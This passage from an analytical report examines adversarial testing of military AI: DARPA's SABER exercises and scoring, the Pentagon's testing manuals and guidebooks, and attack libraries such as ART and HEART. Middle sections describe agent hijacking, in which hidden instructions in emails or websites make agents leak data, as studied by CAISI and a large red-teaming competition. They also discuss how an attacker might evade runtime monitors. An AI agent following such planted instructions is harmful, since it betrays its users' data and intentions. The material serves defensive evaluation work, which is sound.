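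For the drone exercise, Bastian defined P as performance under attack divided by performance without one, but the accompanying table divides the mission failure rate under attack by the success rate without one. Suppose a drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 20% under attack. Using success rates for both, P is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Using the failure rate under attack, P is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, which would mean the attack had no effect. DARPA presumably means success rates for both, which matches the solicitation.

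### Could ARTE be a pass mark?

ARTE would be a poor measure for deciding whether the vehicle or drone itself passes, because a low score can mean either that the system is robust or that the red team did badly. Adversarial accuracy is ambiguous in the same way.

The scores are also hard to compare across systems. DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost after each exercise's baseline experiment, so a T of 0.4 could mean two days in one exercise and two weeks in another. P also doesn't show the actual level of performance. A vehicle slowed from 20 to 10 mph has the same P as one slowed from 6 to 3 mph, but perhaps only the first would still deliver its supplies in time.

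Bastian described 1/ARTE as a proxy for operational security risk. However, 1/ARTE falls as attacks become more damaging, quicker or cheaper, so it is lowest for the systems at most risk. It would make more sense as a rough measure of how hard a system is to attack.

A buyer could set a clearer standard by fixing the attacker's resources. For example, a vehicle might have to keep an average speed of 15 mph against any attack that a skilled red team can prepare in two weeks for $50,000. The time and money would limit the attacker, much as ε does in a test on images. The standard would still depend on the red team's skill, but officials could see what the vehicle had withstood and whether it was still fast enough for the mission.

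Any such standard also needs enough test runs, which are expensive with real vehicles. Suppose a drone completes 8 of 10 missions without an attack and 4 of 10 with one. P is then 0.5, a serious loss if the attack caused it. But even if the attack had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six. With only a week for each experiment, DARPA may struggle to get much stronger evidence, especially if it divides the runs among several attacks and levels of access.

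### SABER's teams and progress to December 2026

DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. SAM Daily (2026), which republishes federal contract notices, lists a $3,888,370 award to BAE Systems dated February 1, 2026. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

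Kitware, which also works on JATIC's tools, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026. It leads the development of physical-world attacks, working with Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, compared with about $33 million in GARD's incomplete public budget figures.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. Three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026, and the drone exercise would start in March 2027. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the experiments took place. In January 2026, its program page, *SABER*, described the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

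Outsiders may never see detailed results from SABER. Participants need secret-level clearances to attend the exercises, and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish, which it did not plan to do for GARD. The secrecy is understandable, since a detailed report on how to stop an Army vehicle would help an enemy, but it also prevents other researchers from rerunning the tests or pointing out a badly chosen baseline, as they could with Armory.

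SABER is not developing defenses either, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. DARPA hopes to pass SABER's methods to organizations including US Cyber Command and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees operational testing of major systems. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said the exercises should lead to AI red-teaming across the department, including when it buys and maintains systems. A well-tested procedure would be useful even if the attack scores stay secret.

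### Language models that read hostile text

GARD was planned before the military began using language models, and SABER deliberately excludes them. SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data, but not generative ones, which produce text or images. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but neglecting older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. That was a fair reason for a small program to concentrate on vehicles and drones.

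Still, the military is exploring uses of language models well beyond answering questions. The Army wants AI agents that monitor its networks and respond to intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes one official who warned that vulnerable agents could leave the Army more exposed than before, because an enemy could attack the agents.

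The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, has studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, website or code repository. The agent may then follow these instructions instead of its user's, for example by sending private data to the attacker.

This is an evasion attack, because the attacker changes the input, not the model. But the limit on pixel changes has no obvious counterpart here, since the attacker can write anything. People can also find attacks by trial and error, without computing gradients.

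CAISI drew four lessons from its early experiments:

1. Testers need to keep improving and expanding shared test frameworks.
2. Tests have to adapt, because a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses.
3. Results for individual tasks can reveal things that an average hides.
4. Testers should try each attack more than once.

Researchers had already learned the second lesson from the broken image defenses of 2018. The fourth lesson matters more for language models than for most image classifiers, because a language model may respond differently to the same input each time. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for developing AI. A success rate for an agent therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

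The same figures show why individual tasks matter. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 82% of the time, and at least one of five almost always would. Unless the testers stopped at two, attempts must have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded easily on others. An organization should want to know which group its own tasks resemble.

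### A competition to hijack 13 models

CAISI later helped analyze a much larger test, a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also took part in the work. Competitors tried to hijack agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They also had to keep the user from noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

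In all, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, an average of nearly 600 per person. They succeeded at least once against every model.

That result is less informative than it sounds. If competitors spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 21,000, and even a model that gave way only once in 10,000 attempts would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once. Attack success rates matter more, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a buyer can't use general ability as a guide to security. CAISI's summary doesn't give the rate for each model, or any figures for an earlier evaluation in which the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US ones.

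After the competition, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Some families of attack worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester who reuses attacks collected from weak models will therefore probably overestimate the security of a strong model.

Competitions are hard to replace with a fixed test. Anyone with the stored attacks can repeat a fixed test, but developers can also train their models to resist those particular attacks. A new competition brings new attacks, but its scores depend on who takes part and how hard they try. CAISI is receiving the competition data and plans to use it to improve its own tests. The draft taxonomy that NIST released in November 2026 may help a little with comparisons, because testers can use its separate index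 of attacks on agents to specify what they tried.

The competition also had some of the artificiality that DARPA criticized in laboratory tests on images. Competitors could make hundreds of attempts and refine their methods as they went, while someone who plants a message for a military agent might get only a few chances and never find out whether the agent read it. A foreign intelligence service, however, could spend far more time on one target than most competitors did. A SABER-style exercise with no access granted in advance could show which difference matters more, but neither of SABER's exercises includes language models.

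## Whether acquisition testing took the tools up (2022–2026)

The Pentagon's test offices have known about GARD's tools since 2022, and in December 2024 the Pentagon issued a rule requiring some tests to include attacks on AI. But there appears to be no public report of anyone using Armory, ART, HEART or Dioptra to test a system the Pentagon was buying.

A tool can go part of the way into Pentagon testing and then stop, so it helps to separate five degrees of uptake:

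| Degree of uptake | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A test office notes the tool | DOT&E, which oversees operational testing, posted a notice on GARD in 2022 |
| Testers can get it | CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, offers HEART and Armory's successor through JATIC |
| Guidance recommends it | A 2025 guidebook recommends adversarial testing and refers readers to JATIC's website |
| A rule or contract requires it | A 2024 manual requires attacks in some tests but names none of the four tools |
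| A test of a system being bought reports using it | No known public example |

### Noted and made available

On May 9, 2022, DOT&E's website carried a notice on DARPA's GARD program. It listed Armory, ART, the APRICOT photographs and Google's deliberately flawed practice defenses as available to researchers. It also repeated DARPA's complaint that tests of robustness often rely on simplistic measures with little bearing on security, but it gave operational testers no advice about using the tools. DOT&E's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page lists GARD with several other research programs that the office was following, including one on models that can assess their own competence. The notice is therefore evidence that DOT&E was interested in the research, but not that it had made any decision about how to test weapons.

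CDAO went further by giving testers the software. Its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, list ART and Armory among CDAO's tools for testing AI. CDAO argued in the slides that such tools have to fit into the software developers already use to build and update models.

Availability is still weak evidence of use, because an office can have free access to a tool for years without staff who have the time or training to run it.

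### What the guidance recommends

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in June 2023 that the Pentagon needed department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the Air Force, counted adversarial AI among the realistic threats to military systems.

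Part of the guidance came 20 months after the audit, in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory. Pentagon instructions and manuals set the requirements, as Jordan and Sparrow (2025) told an audience of testers that June in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*.

The guidebook makes a good case for adversarial testing. Military testers usually choose a limited number of conditions and estimate performance between them. If a drone detects 90% of vehicles from 100 meters away and 80% from 200 meters, testers would expect about 85% from 150 meters, which is reasonable when performance changes smoothly with distance. But a machine-learning model might detect only 20% of vehicles when they are seen from a particular angle or are next to a particular pattern, and evenly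 spaced tests would probably miss this. The usual methods therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers should search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. PGD does this by changing pixels, and a red team can do it with a whole vehicle. The guidebook compares adversarial testing of a model to testing a complete weapon against enemy attacks, which the Pentagon already treats as normal.

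The need for simulators is a practical obstacle. According to the guidebook, the tools for automated adversarial testing of AI-enabled systems all assume that testers have an accredited simulator, one that the Pentagon has approved for the purpose. ART needs only a model and some data, but a search that involves a whole vehicle needs a simulator, because nobody can repeat a field test thousands of times. By the guidebook's summary, however, CDAO does not think simulations are ready for realistic mission tests of AI.

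CDAO has its own test frameworks, most of them dated April 2024. They cover the four kinds of testing that CDAO distinguishes, and adversarial attack comes up in three:

- **Tests of the model:** Red teaming and other adversarial tests are among the suggested methods.
- **Tests of the integrated system:** Security is one of five core activities. Testers should write a threat model, derive test cases from it and use automated tests to look for new weaknesses.
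- **Operational tests:** Testers should create adversarial examples, and develop metrics for whether a system's features make it more or less vulnerable.

The last recommendation shows how little the Pentagon had standardized by then. Testers who followed it would each have to invent a metric before reporting a result, and could easily invent different ones.

The guidebook does not set a common score either. It describes metrics for AI models as an area of active research and suggests that testers help each program derive minimum acceptable levels from its mission. Its checklist includes questions about whether anyone has examined the training data for poisoning and whether testers have adequately characterized the model's robustness, but programs may skip questions that don't apply. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing and refers readers to JATIC's documentation website for more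 on automated tools, but it does not specifically recommend using HEART.

The Department of Defense (2025) followed with a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, show plans to add an online appendix on AI-enabled systems to a guidebook on cyber testing. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the Pentagon issued a manual in March 2026 for cyber testing of all its systems during development.

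### What the rules require

The main rule is *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E wrote and which took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines whether a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, whether it does enough damage.

Whether adversarial testing is mandatory depends on which part of the manual applies:

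| What the passage covers | Key word | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Operational and live fire testing in general | "will" | Use scientific methods to measure model performance, with robustness to adversarial inputs as one example |
| The AI model by itself | "may" | Track performance, including under adversarial attack |
| Survivability and lethality | "must" | Include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |
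| Test plans | "must" | Allow for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as malicious poisoning |

The firmest requirement thus applies to survivability and lethality tests. Attacks on the model alone, which ART and HEART were built to carry out, are optional.

The manual doesn't set a minimum attack strength, even for the firm requirement. Armory's two patch attacks differed greatly in the damage they did, yet a tester could run either and truthfully report having included evasion. Even the weak attack in IBM's drone tutorial would arguably meet the requirement.

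Some of the definitions are also too loose to help. The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than the copying of someone else's model. It defines interrogation as questioning an AI system to get information, so an analyst's routine question would qualify. It has no entry for counter-AI techniques. A program under pressure to finish could technically comply with the rule while doing very little testing.

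The manual doesn't set a pass mark. A program's test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will tailor others to the mission. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the model reports. Suppose a set of images contains 160 trucks, and a detector reports 100, of which 80 are real. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. If patches then hide half of the real trucks it had found, it reports 60, of which 40 are real, so precision falls to 67% and recall to 25%. These metrics would work well for adversarial testing if testers calculated them with and without an attack, but the manual doesn't tell them to.

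In other ways, the manual removes obstacles that outside researchers often face. Program managers must make sure that testers can get the training data, the trained models and their technical specifications, which a white-box attack needs. Testers must also hold back an independent set of test data that represents real operations and that the developers never see. NIST's TrojAI tests also relied on hidden data.

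The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it doesn't cover the department's chatbots or AI agents. DOT&E intends to add both types of AI once test procedures for them mature. It can approve exceptions for the programs it oversees.

DoD Directive 3000.09 of 2023 sets a separate rule for autonomous weapons. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, a review panel must check the plans for testing such a weapon before formal development begins. The plans must show that the weapon will be reliable and effective under realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. This requirement is a stronger incentive than a guidebook, because a program that neglects adversary action may not get permission to start development. But the guidebook's summary of the directive lists no particular attack, tool or score.

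The manual cites section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act as the source of CDAO's leading role in assuring that AI is reliable. It also makes CDAO responsible for coordinating with the other test offices on developing and using shared tools. CDAO could use this role to promote HEART or another tool as a standard, but the manual doesn't name Armory, ART, HEART or Dioptra.

### Has anyone used them on a system being bought?

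DOT&E's 2022 notice, its AI manual and the chapter on test resources in its latest annual report give no example of any of the four tools being used to test a system being bought. The JATIC contracts with public details, such as the Army's for armory-library and Kitware's, paid companies to build tools. They are evidence that the Pentagon wanted the software, but not that it used it to accept or reject a product. The most detailed public account of a Pentagon tester using HEART appears to be a fictional example in IBM's drone tutorial.

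Testers may still have used the tools without leaving a public record of it. The Pentagon has good reason to classify a report on how to fool one of its detectors, and a contractor may treat its test results as confidential. A public report could also describe a result without naming the software used. ART is free, so a supplier could have run it without any contract mentioning it.

DOT&E's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* gives an idea of its priorities. DOT&E asks for stand-ins for a long list of enemy equipment, including fighter aircraft, hypersonic missiles, diesel-electric submarines and radar jammers, so that testers can see how American systems perform against them. It doesn't ask for an equivalent collection of attacks on AI models. For AI, it mainly wants people skilled in software integration and data analysis, and a credible simulated range for autonomous systems. The range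 would at least help with the shortage of simulators.

### Fewer testers and faster purchases

The manual created work that the test offices were poorly equipped to do. Less than two months after it took effect, DOT&E warned in its annual report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). DOT&E hoped its new manuals would help but also wanted more resources. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing likewise describes methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging" (Department of Defense web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*).

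Anyone could download ART and Armory for free, so attack libraries were not scarce. Testers more likely lacked people who could choose a suitable attack and interpret the result, as well as military data and simulators to run the attack on.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that roughly halved DOT&E's staff. In March 2026, the office was still planning to study the effects of "recent T&E workforce reductions" and to identify where the department lacked expertise in new technology. Adversarial testing of AI is vulnerable to such cuts because adaptive attacks require skilled people who understand the model, and there are few of them.

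DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports the defense secretary's strategy for speeding up acquisition and announces an overhaul of test policy and manuals. The requirement to attack AI systems in tests may therefore become clearer or weaker. DOT&E also wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three.

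Combining the stages helps robustness because a contractor that attacks its model early can still collect more data or retrain, which is far cheaper than fixing a finished drone. The danger is that the government will rely on attacks that the contractor chose and ran itself, just as the defenses that failed in 2018 had been tested by their own inventors.

Short schedules might even make programs more likely to use the tools. A 90-day project like Swarm Forge has no time for a nine-month exercise like SABER's, but it could run an automated attack on its model in less than an hour, and that may be its only adversarial test.

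### Should the Pentagon require the tools?

One argument for a requirement is that optional tests are easy to drop when a program is late. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), an article in a journal for test professionals, describes evaluating a model's vulnerabilities as a gap in current practice, and a source of serious risk where failures would have severe consequences. A shared tool would also make suppliers' results easier to compare, since a supplier that chooses its own attack can get a better score by choosing a weak one.

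A public attack is also about the least a capable enemy would try. If a model collapses under one, it isn't ready for a field exercise, and the program has learned this at almost no cost. Withstanding the attack is much weaker evidence that a model is ready.

White-box tests arguably assume unrealistic access, since an enemy would first have to steal the model's weights. Testing at several levels of access and reporting all the results, as DARPA plans to do in SABER, would address this problem. Commanders would then know how much a model's robustness depends on keeping its weights secret.

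Sometimes the government has too little access for a white-box test. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods researchers develop don't suit military purchases, because one organization builds the system and another tests it. According to the guidebook, testers may be unable even to query a model separately from the system around it. The manual's rules on access should help, but only if the program manager writes them into the contract before signing, while the government can still choose another supplier. Without the weights, testers can try black-box attacks if the supplier lets them send inputs to the model. If it doesn't, they have to attack the complete system, and ART and HEART are of little use, so a contract clause on access is probably more useful than one that names a tool.

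The lack of military data is a weaker objection. Testers can't learn how a detector will perform over a battlefield from GARD's public images of streets and simulated cities, but they can use their own images in ART and HEART. The manual already requires independent data that represents real operations, so testers could run the attacks on those images. They would still need to collect enough images and label them by hand.

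The objection that fixed attacks become outdated is harder to answer. Once a rule names a set of attacks, suppliers will train against that set, and their scores will rise faster than their models' real robustness. A rule that named ART would also make the Pentagon depend on a library whose development has slowed. Regular updates and retesting would help, and the manual already tells programs to decide what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. But neither replaces a person who designs an attack for the model in question. A sensible rule would treat the shared attacks as a minimum and add an adaptive attack for systems whose failure could kill people.

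Another problem with a pass mark for models is that the rest of the system may catch their mistakes. The guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the main model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when it flags the output as unreliable. Suppose an attack cuts the main model's accuracy to 10%, the monitor catches 90% of the attacked inputs, and the backup is right 80% of the time. The system is then right 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1), although its main model would fail almost any test. But an adaptive attacker would try to evade the monitor too. If the monitor caught only 20% of the attacked inputs, the system would be right 24% of the time. Testers therefore need to attack the model and the monitor together.

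A badly chosen pass mark can also make a system worse. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose supplier earns more for catching a higher share of attacks. Training then pushes the model toward false alarms. If the detector samples the air every ten minutes and 10% of clean samples set it off, soldiers will hear about 14 false alarms a day and will probably start to ignore them. A contract that rewarded only accuracy under attack would carry a similar risk, since adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

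A workable requirement would set minimum accuracy both with and without an attack, and let the testers choose the software. For example, a contract might require a drone's detector to find at least 90% of vehicles in unaltered images and 70% of those carrying a printed patch up to half a meter wide. An independent team with full access to the system would have two weeks to design the patches. The government would supply 400 images, each of a different vehicle, that the developer had never seen. The detector would have to find about 296 of the 400 patched vehicles, or 74%, for the government to be reasonably sure that the true rate was above 70%. The team could start with HEART, which might be enough to defeat a weak model on the first day, then spend the remaining time on its own attacks.
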